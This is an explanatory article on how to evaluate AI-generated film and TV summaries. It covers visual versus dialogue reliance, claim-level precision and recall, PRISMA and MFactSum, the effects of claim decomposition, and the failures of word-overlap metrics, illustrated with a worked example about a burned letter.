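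*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) defines an error of order much as the "wrong order or cause" label does, as two events that both happen but in the reverse of the stated order. If a film has flashbacks, the checker also has to compare the order given in the summary with the order of events in the story, which may differ from their order on screen. A childhood quarrel comes before a funeral even if the film shows the quarrel later.

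That definition leaves out claims about cause, which are common in plot summaries. One way to check them is to replace the causal word with "and then", putting the events in order. "Anna burns the letter because Mr Hale demands the rent" becomes "Mr Hale demands the rent, and then Anna burns the letter", which is true, so only the cause remains to be checked. The checker should look for a line or an action that connects the two events, such as Anna telling someone that the letter contained money for the rent. If there is none, the demand and the burning just happen to be in the same scene, and the claim should be recorded as a wrong cause.

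## Testing whether the summary uses the picture or only the dialogue

A summary can be free of invented events and wrong names and still contain only what the model could have learned from the dialogue. Such a summary omits what the scene record lists as "facts only seen", such as Anna burning the letter. Summaries usually contain far fewer visual facts than facts from the dialogue, so a tester has to count the two separately. Otherwise, a good score on the dialogue can make a poor score on the picture hard to notice.

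### Why dialogue dominates

Dialogue conveys a lot of plot in little text. In the 94 films that Shaar and colleagues collected for LF-VideoQA, the subtitles average about 14,000 tokens per film. The frames and sound of a 112-minute film take about 47 times as many at Gemini's low resolution. The dialogue also includes names and events that a model would otherwise have to work out from the frames.

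Summaries written by people also favour dialogue. In *Integrating Video and Text*, Pennec, Liu and colleagues (2025) used SummScreen3D, a dataset of soap-opera episodes with human-written summaries. Their software classified only about 14.5% of the facts in those summaries as visual, so a summary that ignored the picture could still include about 85.5% of the facts. Models trained on such summaries can come to favour dialogue too. Modular-Kosmos, an older system that Mahon and Lapata trained on this dataset, summarised one episode of *The Bold and the Beautiful* mostly in sentences about what someone "says", "tells" or "asks".

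The wording of the request also matters. Pennec's group found that a model told simply to summarise tends to leave out visual details, even when it is given written descriptions of them.

### Subtitle bias in TVQA

Researchers noticed this problem years before models could process a whole film. TVQA, a 2018 dataset, has about 150,000 five-option questions on short clips from six television series. The questions were meant to combine something said with a visual cue, such as what House was saying before he leaned over the bed, so answering them was expected to require both the subtitles and the picture.

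Winterbottom, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On Modality Bias in the TVQA Dataset*, trained versions of one model on different inputs and found that subtitles were usually enough to answer the dataset's questions. The versions answered about 45% of the questions correctly from the picture alone, 68% from the subtitles alone and 72% from both. When a model had subtitles and answered correctly, its visual features on average supported the right answer less than the wrong ones.

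Even the 45% score may reflect little use of the picture. In *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020), a model trained on TVQA's questions and answer options, without the clips or subtitles, scored 48.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. The two studies used different models, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but a picture-only score clearly needs a baseline with no picture.

When a model scores low using only the picture, the questions may not need the picture or the model may be unable to use it. Madvil, Bitton and Schwartz (2023), in *Read, Look or Listen?*, separated these explanations by giving people only one input at a time. They used the answers to 650 questions about *Friends* to train classifiers, which then estimated what share of the dataset's questions people could answer from each input. The estimates were 63% for the picture, 61% for the subtitles and 62% for the sound,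 so the questions didn't favour text. But the model they tested, MERLOT Reserve, scored higher from the subtitles (69%) than from the picture (57%). It scored 81% from all three inputs, and 41% on 150 new questions that couldn't be answered from any single input.

Averages can also hide what happens on individual questions. Park, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, quote TVQA's own results for people, who scored 62% from the video, 73% from the subtitles and 89% from both. This looks like evidence that the questions need both inputs, but people could have answered some questions from the video and others from the subtitles. Park's group therefore scores each question separately, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

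Importance of the picture = result with both inputs − result with subtitles alone

A score of 1 means the model got the answer right only when the picture was added, and 0 means the picture made no difference. A score of −1 means the model got the answer right from the subtitles but wrong when the picture was added. If adding the picture corrects ten of a model's answers and makes ten others wrong, its average accuracy stays the same.

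### The basic test

The same approach works for a summary, with facts in place of questions.

1. **List the facts first.** Take them from the scene record and label each one as visual or spoken before reading any summary.
2. **Make three summaries with the same model.** Give it only the dialogue, then only the silent picture, then both. Use the same request and word limit each time, and check the actual lengths, because a longer summary has room for more facts.
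3. **Mark which facts each summary includes.** Without dialogue, the model may not know anyone's name, so accept "a woman burns a letter" as the action in the picture-only summary.
4. **Compare visual and spoken facts separately.** Then look for individual facts that appear in one summary and disappear from another.

Suppose the reference list for the film about the letter has 40 facts, of which 10 are visual:

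| Summary made from | Visual facts included (of 10) | Spoken facts included (of 30) | Who burns the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 1 | 20 | Tom |
| Picture only | 4 | 3 | A woman |
| Both | 2 | 21 | Tom |

Adding the picture to the dialogue raises recall from 21 of 40 facts (52.5%) to 23 (57.5%). But only one of the extra facts is visual, and the model still makes the most serious mistake. The picture-only summary shows that the model had a usable frame of the burning and read the action correctly, but with both inputs it followed Tom's confession instead.

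The other missing visual facts are harder to interpret. A picture-only summary has no conversations to report, so it has more room for details such as a coat or a stove. When a model also has the dialogue, it may omit these details to make room for more important ones, but naming Tom as the person who burned the letter is an error regardless of the summary's length.

The visual fact in the dialogue-only summary could be a lucky guess, prior knowledge of the film or a labelling mistake. It still counts towards the baseline, so the picture added one fact here rather than two.

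A single film has too few visual facts to measure a small effect. If a model's summaries include about a quarter of the visual facts, a tester needs at least 400 facts per condition to distinguish a gain of six percentage points from chance. At 20 facts per episode, that means about 20 episodes.

### Pennec and colleagues' soap-opera test

Pennec and colleagues ran a version of this test in December 2025 using SummScreen3D, a dataset of 5,421 episodes that last 30 to 60 minutes and have transcripts naming each speaker. They made summaries of the 296 test episodes and scored the facts in the summaries of the 268 that had a suitable reference summary.

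Their score, MFactSum, uses Gemini 1.5 Flash to split each reference summary into facts and label each fact as visual or textual in two separate steps. One step uses the transcript to check whether a full account of it would contain the fact. The other uses only the fact and some labelled examples. A fact counts as visual only if both steps label it visual, and otherwise as textual. The model then checks which facts the new summary supports.

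MFactSum = (visual recall + textual recall) ÷ 2

An average reference summary has about 20 visual facts and 118 textual ones, so each visual fact affects the score about six times as much as a textual one.

The researchers compared three ways of making a summary. The model received the transcript alone, the transcript with the full video, or a screenplay-like document that they built in four steps:

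1. Software finds pauses in the dialogue and extends each one to a clip of at least ten seconds. The clips cover about a quarter of the episode.
2. A video language model describes each clip. Gemini also receives the matching lines of the transcript, so that it can name the characters.
3. Software inserts the descriptions into the transcript at the right times.
4. The model summarises the combined document, with instructions to include important visual details, actions and locations.

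| Model and input | Visual recall | Textual recall | MFactSum | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, transcript only | 21.5% | 42.4% | 32.0 | 574 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, transcript and video | 27.5% | 43.0% | 35.2 | 688 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, screenplay-like document | 33.0% | 45.1% | 39.1 | 601 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, transcript only | 16.2% | 38.0% | 27.1 | 719 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, transcript and video | 23.7% | 37.5% | 30.6 | 889 |
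| Qwen2-VL-72B, screenplay-like document | 24.4% | 35.5% | 29.9 | 750 |

Giving Gemini the video raised its visual recall by 5.9 percentage points, or just over one extra fact per episode. Even this may overstate the video's effect, because the summaries made with video were 20% longer and Gemini was prompted to include visual details only in those summaries.

The screenplay-like document added another 5.6 points, which Pennec's group describes as 20% more visual information. This amounts to about one more fact, though the summary was also shorter. For Qwen, the document barely changed visual recall and slightly lowered the overall score. Both models date from 2024, and each result comes from a single run.

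Gemini recalled 21.5% of the visual facts without video, which is surprising because those facts are supposed to be absent from the transcript. Pennec and colleagues suggest that the judge model sometimes accepted ambiguous facts. Mislabelled facts would add only about three points if 7% of the "visual" facts were really spoken and Gemini recalled them at its usual 42%. Gemini may also have inferred some actions from the dialogue or drawn on its training data, since the episodes are old and have summaries online.

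When the researchers gave Gemini the same screenplay-like document but asked only for a complete summary of every subplot, visual recall fell from 33.0% to 20.6%, slightly below the score without any video. The summaries were about the same length and the document still contained the visual descriptions, but Gemini left many of them out. A test that uses such a request may therefore measure which visual details the model includes rather than which ones it can recognize.

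When the descriptions no longer named the characters, visual recall rose slightly to 34.4%, textual recall fell from 45.1% to 43.3%, and the MFactSum score hardly changed. Pennec's group thinks the model could usually infer the names from nearby dialogue. The soap-opera transcripts include speaker names, which makes this easier than it would be with ordinary subtitles. MFactSum also measures only recall, so a wrong name in an extra claim doesn't lower the score.

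One of the researchers labelled 573 facts from four episodes by hand and classed 151 of them (26%) as visual. The classifier was right about 93% of the facts it called visual, but it found only about half of the researcher's 151, so its figure of 14.5% visual facts for the whole dataset is probably too low. The missed facts were counted as textual, which means textual recall also partly measures use of the picture. The classifier may have missed some because the labelled examples treat a disbelieving look in a character's eyes as something a reader could deduce from conversation. The comparison between systems is more reliable than the absolute figures because the same kind of labelling errors affected each system.

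Clips taken from pauses are a good but incomplete source of visual facts. They contained 68% of the 151 visual facts, compared with 36% for random clips of the same total length.

An episode of *Guiding Light* illustrates the differences. In the reference summary, Cassie pours some of Jonathan's painkillers into her hand just as Josh and Reva walk in. The summary made from the screenplay-like document mentions the pills in her hand. The one made directly from the video says that the others accuse her of wanting to kill Jonathan but leaves out the pills, so the accusation seems to have no basis.

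Pennec's group reports visual recall of 67% and 17% for these two summaries. The classifier had found only six visual facts in this episode, so the percentages correspond to four facts and one, a difference of three.

The summary with more visual facts also lists a couch, a bookshelf, a lamp and a potted plant, which hardly matter to the story. It says Gus covers Lizzie's mouth and forces her towards an exit, which the reference doesn't mention. Recall can't show whether that happened, so a tester who asks for more visual detail also has to check the precision of the extra claims.

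ROUGE, an older score that counts words and phrases shared with a reference, would not have shown the improvement. On its single-word version, Gemini scored 46.7 with the full video, 41.5 without it and 40.2 with the screenplay-like document, which produced the summaries with the most visual facts.

### Removing the video in MovieRecapsQA

Another study found that models gave better answers without the picture, at least by its own scoring. For *MovieRecapsQA*, Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026) built 8,231 questions from YouTube recaps of 60 films. GPT-4.1 extracted facts from the recap narration, turned them into questions and removed the characters' names. The researchers also used a model to sort the questions by whether they required the dialogue, the picture or both.

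For each question, the models received a silent recap excerpt averaging 73 seconds and the subtitles for the matching part of the film, which averaged 14 minutes. The researchers then repeated the test with the excerpt alone and with the subtitles alone. GPT-4.1 mini scored the factuality of each answer from 0 to 5.

These are the scores on the 1,774 questions that were supposed to require the picture:

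| Model | Excerpt and subtitles | Excerpt only | Subtitles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.43 | 3.54 | 3.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.17 | 3.15 | 3.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.65 | 2.78 | 3.77 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 3.35 | 2.78 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.28 | 3.49 | 3.10 |
| MiniCPM-o | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.17 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 2.88 | 2.82 | 2.93 |

Removing the video excerpt and leaving only the subtitles raised the commercial models' average score by 0.73 on visual questions, 0.49 on dialogue questions and 0.70 on questions that required both. The average excludes Nova Lite, which has no subtitles-only result. The open models' average changed little, although Qwen2.5-VL did worse without the excerpt. Shaar and colleagues conclude that visual input disrupts the commercial models' answers.

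Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.93 on picture questions without the picture, while people who had both the picture and the dialogue scored 3.84. The comparison is rough because the people answered only a sample of the questions. Still, it suggests that some of the questions don't require the picture or that the score doesn't measure accuracy well.

The scoring method may explain part of the result. The judge model compares each answer with facts from the recap narration and the subtitles, without access to the video, and is instructed to penalise unsupported additions strictly. If the narration describes Anna burning a letter and a model adds that the stove is iron, the judge may mark that detail as unsupported even if it is true. An answer based on subtitles contains fewer such details, and the judge can check what it does contain.

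The excerpt and the subtitles are also hard to align. The excerpt is about a minute of edited shots, sometimes out of order, while the subtitles cover nearly twelve times as much running time, so a model has to match lines to shots. Removing the excerpt removes this problem, which would be smaller with the original film and synchronised subtitles.

Memory may also have helped the models, since the films include well-known titles such as *Fight Club* and *Avatar*. The study didn't test the models with neither input, so it doesn't measure how much a model could answer from the question and its memory alone.

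None of this rules out real interference from the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.12 points lower with the excerpt than without it, a large difference on a five-point scale. The result is good evidence that adding pictures doesn't automatically improve an answer, but weaker evidence that a model would write a more accurate summary without the film's picture.

### Adding the video in LF-VideoQA

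LF-VideoQA, published in November 2026 by many of the same researchers, found a large benefit from video. The evidence for each of its questions about what characters know and believe comes from an average of 4.2 scenes spread over 23 minutes.

Each question has a list of claims that a correct answer should make. Some are core claims, which a complete answer must include, and others only give context. A judge model decides whether an answer states, contradicts or omits each claim. The researchers then calculate three scores:

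- Recall (R) = core claims stated ÷ all core claims
- Precision (P) = listed claims stated ÷ (listed claims stated + listed claims contradicted)
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The judge ignores anything outside the list, so an answer about Anna could mention an iron stove without losing credit even if the stove was not made of iron.

Only two of the open models in the study received the film itself, as silent frames taken every five seconds:

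| Input | F1 for Qwen3.6 | F1 for Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | 0.165 | 0.064 |
| Silent video | 0.099 | 0.003 |
| Silent video and subtitles | 0.304 | 0.071 |
| Written descriptions of the video | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Written descriptions and subtitles | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| Screenplay | 0.505 | 0.290 |

Adding the video to the subtitles raised Qwen3.6's F1 by 84% and its recall from 14.9% to 27.9%. Its recalls with subtitles alone and silent video alone add up to only 23.5%, so some claims probably required Qwen to combine the two.

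Part of the gain may come from Qwen declining fewer questions, since an answer that declines a question omits every claim. Its hedging rate, by a word-based measure, fell from 0.77 with subtitles to 0.12 with both inputs. The video seems to have provided useful information too, because contradictions rose much less than correct claims did, from 14.5% to 16.7% of listed claims. If Qwen had only declined fewer questions, contradictions should have increased along with correct claims.

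That information may have included the names marked on the frames, which the subtitles mostly lack. A fairer test of the picture's value would compare labelled frames with a transcript that also names the speakers.

Adding the video barely raised Gemma 4's recall, from 5.5% to 6.2%, while the share of listed claims it contradicted rose from 6.1% to 22.6%. The video made the model more likely to give a definite answer, but that answer was often wrong.

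In the test with written descriptions, Gemma scored 0.036 when it answered from the subtitles and its own descriptions of the film. Qwen3.6 scored 0.22 from the same material. This suggests that Gemma described enough of the film for another model to use, but couldn't combine the information itself.

Qwen3.6 did better with the video than with its own written descriptions, while Pennec's group found the opposite for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two tests used different tasks and different kinds of descriptions. LF-VideoQA's descriptions covered the whole film, while those in the soap-opera test came only from pauses. Qwen also did worse, scoring 0.201, when it searched the film with tools that let it search the subtitles and inspect selected clips.

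The researchers used the screenplays to write the questions and expected answers, so a model given the screenplay had the same source as the answer key. The screenplay scores therefore reflect more than what the models missed on screen. Even with the screenplay, Qwen3.6 reached only 0.505, so better vision alone wouldn't solve the task.

### What the two studies support

| | MovieRecapsQA | LF-VideoQA |
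|---|---|---|
| Picture | About 73 seconds of edited recap | Whole film, one frame every five seconds |
| Dialogue | Subtitles for about 14 minutes | Subtitles for the whole film |
| Questions | Events, characters and settings in one recap segment | Characters' knowledge and beliefs across several scenes |
| Films | 1980 to 2024 | 2023 or later |
| Models that received video | Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 |
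| Extra detail in an answer | Loses credit if the judge finds no support | Has no effect |
| Effect of the picture | Lower factuality for most commercial models | Much higher F1 for Qwen3.6, almost no gain for Gemma 4 |

The two results can both be true. A model that receives the picture may include more of the required facts and also add more details that a judge can't confirm. LF-VideoQA rewards the required facts and ignores the unconfirmed details, while MovieRecapsQA penalises those details. Neither study scored the same answers both ways, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from scoring and how much from the models and inputs.

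LF-VideoQA is closer to summarising a film, because the model has to connect distant scenes. It supports the claim that subtitles alone leave out much of the story and that at least one open model of 2026 can recover some of it from the picture. Gemma's result shows that this ability varies between models. MovieRecapsQA supports testing whether an extra input makes a model's answers worse, as well as whether it improves them.

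Both studies test models with questions, which direct the model to particular details. A model that can identify who burned the letter may still leave Anna out of its summary, just as Gemini left out visual facts that it had in writing. Neither study includes a commercial model from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families, so anyone using one has to run the test on it directly.

### Finding out why a visual fact is missing

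When a summary omits or contradicts a visual fact, a few follow-up checks can narrow down the cause. For the burning letter, the tester goes through them in order and stops at the first "no":

| Check | Likely cause if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the model receive a frame from between 00:41:20 and 00:41:26? | Frame sampling skipped the shot. |
| Given only the silent frames from the kitchen scene, does it describe a woman burning a letter? | It can't read the action from those frames. |
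| Given the whole film and its dialogue, does it say that Anna burns the letter when the tester asks what happens after Mr Hale leaves? | It followed Tom's confession, misidentified Anna or lost track of the scene. |
| Does the event appear when the request for a summary asks for important actions that nobody mentions? | It can find the event but doesn't select it for a summary. |

If the last answer is yes, the original request was probably the problem. The tester should run each check several times in separate conversations, because a model may include the event in one summary and leave it out of the next. The questions shouldn't mention fire, a letter or Anna, since any of these could suggest the answer.

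## Scoring a summary for accuracy and completeness

A checker who has labelled every claim in a summary can turn the labels into scores for precision and recall. The scores depend on how the checker divides sentences into claims and what they compare the claims with, so two people can score the same summary very differently without either making a mistake.

### From claims to a score

1. **List the reference facts.** Take the facts that matter to the story from the scene record, and mark the critical ones. Do this before reading the summary.
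2. **Split the summary into claims.** According to *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024), a good claim contains a single fact, keeps the meaning of the original, can be verified, and makes sense without the surrounding text. "She burns it" fails the last test.
3. **Judge each claim against the film.** Mark it true or false, and label the error if it is false.
4. **Look for each reference fact in the summary.** *Minimal Clips, Maximum Salience* (2025) uses a strict rule that works well here. The summary has to contain the fact's meaning explicitly, and the judge has to quote or paraphrase the relevant passage. Rewording is fine, but a fact that the summary only implies doesn't count.
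5. **Calculate precision, recall and F1.**

Suppose the reference list for the film about the letter has 20 facts, and a model writes this summary:

"Anna and her sister Ruth share a house. Anna takes a letter from Ruth's coat, and Tom burns it in the kitchen stove. Tom tells Ruth that he burned it. Anna then argues about money with their landlord, Mr Hale, who says the rent is two months late. She throws Tom out of the house. At the end, Ruth goes to Anna's door."

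| Claim | Judgement | On the reference list? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ruth are sisters. | True | Yes |
| Anna and Ruth share a house. | True | Yes |
| Anna takes a letter from Ruth's coat. | True | Yes |
| Tom burns the letter. | Wrong person | No |
| The letter burns in the kitchen stove. | True | No |
| Tom tells Ruth that he burned the letter. | True | Yes |
| Anna argues with Mr Hale about money. | True | Yes |
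| The argument comes after Tom's confession. | Wrong order | No |
| Mr Hale is the sisters' landlord. | True | Yes |
| Mr Hale says the rent is two months late. | True | Yes |
| Anna throws Tom out of the house. | Invented event | No |
| Ruth goes to Anna's door. | True | Yes |

Nine of the 12 claims are true, so precision is 0.75. The summary includes 8 of the 20 reference facts, so recall is 0.40. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.40 ÷ 1.15 = 0.52. The counts of true claims and matched facts differ because one true claim, about where the letter burned, is not on the reference list.

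F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A summary that contained only "Anna and Ruth are sisters" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.53, but F1 would be 0.10. *OmniCapBench* (2026), a benchmark for video descriptions, uses F1 so that a model can't get a high score by writing very little or by adding a lot of speculation.

F1 gives minor and critical facts the same weight. If the summary correctly said that Anna burned the letter, F1 would rise from 0.52 to 0.58. If it instead kept that error and added two minor facts from the list, F1 would rise to 0.61, but the reader would still misunderstand the plot. The checker should therefore also report how many critical events the summary includes and how many of its errors are critical.

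It also helps to calculate recall separately for the beginning, middle and end of the film. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI summaries of novels, found that even the strongest models gave too much weight to the end of the book.

Some benchmarks give the whole summary a single mark instead. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), which covers very short dramas, uses a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions put a summary that invents an event in the same band as one that misses the main point. A developer can't tell from the mark alone which of these problems to fix.

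Error counts can also hide differences in how much correction summaries need. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, reviewers corrected 47.4% of Qwen3.8-27B's overviews of short clips and 41.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But 16.0% of Gemini's overviews needed changes to 16 or more words, compared with 12.0% of Qwen's.

### PRISMA

*A Modular Approach for Multimodal Summarization of TV Shows* (Mahon and Lapata, 2024) introduced the claim-based method for television summaries, a score called PRISMA (Precision and Recall Evaluation of Summary Facts). It adapts *FActScore* (2023), which splits a text into small facts and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. FActScore doesn't measure recall, so a model can score well by writing only a few safe facts.

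Mahon and Lapata compared generated summaries with summaries written by fans of the shows instead of with Wikipedia. GPT-4 Turbo split each generated summary into about 70 facts and checked them against the fan's summary to measure precision. It then split the fan's summary into facts and checked them against the generated one to measure recall. PRISMA is the F1 score of precision and recall. A repeated fact counts as unsupported, so repetition lowers the score.

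A fan's summary leaves out most of what happens in an episode, and PRISMA counts any fact missing from that summary as unsupported, even if the fact is true. Mahon and Lapata did this deliberately because they assumed that a fact the fan left out was irrelevant. PRISMA's precision therefore combines accuracy with relevance.

PRISMA's precision figures are easy to misread because a true detail lowers precision if the reference summaries omit it. When Mahon and Lapata scored one fan's summaries against those of other fans, precision was only 71.1%. Most of the remaining 28.9% were probably true details that the other fans had omitted. Their best system had a precision of 42.3%, a recall of 48.5% and a PRISMA score of 45.2. The other 57.7% of its facts were not supported by the reference summaries, but they were not necessarily all false.

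Someone who wants to measure hallucination should therefore judge precision against the film and use the reference list only for recall. In the worked example, PRISMA would count the true claim about the kitchen stove as unsupported, and precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.67.

PRISMA matched people's preferences better than ROUGE, the older word-overlap score. For each of eight episodes, five people watched the episode and ranked five summaries, one by a fan and four by different systems. Across the five sources, the correlation with people's preferences was 0.79 for PRISMA and 0.59 for ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. With only five sources, this is weak evidence. PRISMA also scored Unlimiformer well above Mistral-7B (41.9 against 34.6), although people liked Unlimiformer's summaries least.

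Mahon and Lapata estimated that all their PRISMA results cost about $1,300, and that human scoring would have taken 400 hours and cost about $15,000. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) later used PRISMA to score summaries of long documents, with the smaller GPT-4o mini as the judge.

### Invented scenes that nobody listed

Another way to calculate precision is to count only the claims on a fixed list that the text states or contradicts, as Shaar and colleagues do in LF-VideoQA.

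Applied to the example, with the 20 reference facts as the list, this rule gives a precision of 0.89. The summary states eight listed facts and contradicts one, "Anna burns the letter". If the list doesn't mention whether Tom has to leave the house or when the argument takes place, neither of the other two errors counts. The model could then add five more invented scenes without lowering its precision:

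| How precision is calculated | Original summary | With five more invented scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All claims, judged against the film | 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 | 9 ÷ 17 = 0.53 |
| All claims, judged against the reference list, as in PRISMA | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 | 8 ÷ 17 = 0.47 |
| Listed claims only, as in LF-VideoQA | 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89 | 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89 |

The rule is reasonable for a question about what a character believes, because it avoids penalising correct details that the answer key omits. In a film summary, though, a model can invent almost anything, so the checker can't list every possible invention in advance and has to start from the claims in the summary.

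### How claim size changes the score

The example summary contains three errors however the checker splits it, but its precision can range from 0.50 to 0.80:

| Size of claim | Claims | True | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Claims in the table above | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Three of the true claims split in two | 15 | 12 | 0.80 |

When each sentence is scored as one claim, a single wrong name makes everything else in the sentence count as false. The finest split divides "Anna takes a letter from Ruth's coat" into "Anna takes a letter" and "The letter is in Ruth's coat", and does the same with the argument and the late rent. This adds three true claims to the count without changing the summary.

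*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on 500 biographies from each of 12 language models. Depending on how software split the text into claims, the average biography contained 20 to 44 claims, and the average share supported by Wikipedia ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%.

Much of that range came from one method, based on grammar, which often produced odd claims, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The other methods scored between 33.0% and 35.3%. The methods that produced the fewest and the most claims both scored 33.0%, so smaller claims don't always raise precision; the effect depends on whether the extra claims come from true or false parts of the text. Even without the grammar-based method, the score for GPT-4's biographies varied from 51.1% to 56.1%, which could easily change the ranking of two similar models.

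Some methods also produced overlapping claims. If software splits one sentence into "Tom burns the letter", "Tom burns the letter in the stove" and "Tom burns the letter in the kitchen stove", and Tom is the wrong character, one error counts three times. Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, so that a splitting mistake doesn't count against the model that wrote the summary. The checker should also remove overlapping claims.

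Larger claims pose a different problem because they can be partly true. In FABLES, GPT-4 extracted 3,158 claims from 130 summaries of novels, or about 24 per summary, and people who had read the novels judged them. GPT-4 was told to include the time, place and cause where possible, which made each claim easier to understand on its own but gave it more details that could be wrong.

The readers judged 90.9% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries fully faithful to the book and 6.7% partly supported. For GPT-4, the figures were 78.2% and 16.0%. Counting partly supported claims as true would shrink the gap between the two models from 12.7 percentage points to 3.4. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and worked from text, so the rates themselves don't apply to current film summaries.

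To compare models fairly, a tester has to use the same rules for splitting every model's summaries into claims and should publish the average number of claims per summary. The number of separate errors per summary is also useful, since it doesn't depend on how finely the tester divides the true parts.

### Why long summaries are rarely free of errors

Even a model that gets nearly every claim right will often make a mistake somewhere in a long summary. If every claim has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and an error in one claim doesn't affect the chance of an error in another, then the chance of at least one error in *n* claims is:

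1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

For 40 claims and a 3% error rate, this is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%.

| Error rate per claim | 12 claims | 40 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 33% | 63% |
| 3% | 31% | 70% | 95% |
| 10% | 72% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

For nine out of ten 40-claim summaries to be free of errors, only about 0.26% of claims could be wrong, or one in 380. Each added claim or event is another chance for an error, which is also why Lee and colleagues' NOAH benchmark finds errors in many more captions than its error rate per event might suggest.

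The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. A model that confuses Anna with Ruth in a breakfast scene may get several later claims wrong as a result. Suppose the 40 claims form ten groups of four, and each group has a 3% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The error rate per claim is still 3%, but only 26% of summaries would contain an error, and those would be much worse, with at least four wrong claims each.

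Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found little clustering of this kind in biographies that GPT-4o wrote from memory. A fact was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no significant link between facts further apart. When the researchers put errors into the first sentence, 91.5% of the facts in the second sentence were correct, compared with 92.0% without them, and the text after the first sentence was no less accurate overall.

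Their correlation compares each fact with the average for the same biography, so it can't show whether some biographies contain many more errors than others. Error rates probably do vary between films. A model may do well on a drama with four characters and badly on one with twenty, so an average error rate of 3% could hide a large difference. A model summarizing a film can also attach two names to the wrong faces, which can cause errors throughout the summary and has no equivalent in a biography.

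One small result for television does fit the formula. Al-Ratrout and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash five to eight questions about each of 20 episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*. It answered 61.2% of the questions correctly but got every question right for only one episode, which is about the number expected if errors were independent.

Individual claims can also become less reliable as a text gets longer. In Zhao's study, 94.5% of the facts were correct when GPT-4o wrote roughly 100 words, and 90.5% when it wrote roughly 500. The researchers attribute the drop to the model using its most reliable knowledge first. A film summary draws on the video instead of memory, but the effect could be similar if a longer summary has to include minor events that the model identifies less reliably.

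Newer models also seem to handle the broad story better than the details. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the subtitles of 1,012 films without the picture. The models were better at stating a film's premise than at writing a synopsis with all the main events. The two tasks differ in more than length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

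A tester comparing models should therefore report both the average precision and the share of summaries with no critical error. The share may matter more to a viewer, who reads one summary at a time.

### Why word overlap misses a swapped name

Before researchers could use language models to check claims, they mostly compared a summary's wording with that of a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts matching words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. All three scores range from 0 to 1.

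Suppose the reference is "Tom lies to Ruth to protect Anna."

| Sentence in the summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom lies to Anna to protect Ruth." (false) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| "To shield Anna, Tom deceives Ruth." (true) | 0.62 | 0 | 0.31 |

The false sentence gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it contains exactly the same words as the reference. The true sentence scores lower on all three measures because it uses different words. In a 300-word summary, a single wrong name changes at most two of the 299 adjacent word pairs, so even ROUGE-2 would barely fall.

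Mahon and Lapata's results show the same weakness on real summaries. Their best system scored 11.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-2, higher than the 9.9 that fans' summaries scored when compared with those of other fans. Viewers still preferred the fans' summaries.

*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* found the problem again in October 2026 with six recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Reviewers accepted 752 overviews of short clips and rejected 392. The accepted overviews averaged 0.358 on BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, and the rejected ones averaged 0.355. An accepted overview had a 51% chance of scoring higher than a rejected one, about the same as a coin toss.

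The reviewers' corrections help explain this, because a typical correction kept 93.5% of the model's words, so wrong and right descriptions were mostly the same. The study comes from Deccan AI, an annotation company with an interest in showing that human correction is valuable, but its result agrees with the earlier work.

### Scoring with questions instead of a reference

All the methods so far need someone to write down what happens in the film. Jung and Kim (2026), in *QEVA*, published in April, use a model to write questions about the video instead. The idea is that a good summary should let a reader answer questions about a video they haven't seen. Their method uses three kinds of question:

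| Kind | Who writes the questions, and from what | What the answers come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A video language model, from the video | The summary | Why does Tom lie to Ruth? |
| Factuality | A text model, from the summary | The video | Who burns the letter: Anna, Ruth, Tom or Mr Hale? |
| Chronology | A video language model, from its own list of events in the video | The summary | Does Anna argue with Mr Hale before Tom confesses? |

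Each set starts with ten questions. Jung and Kim used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the video model and GPT-4o as the text model. For the example summary, the expected answer to the factuality question would be "Tom", as the summary states. The video model should answer "Anna", which reveals the error.

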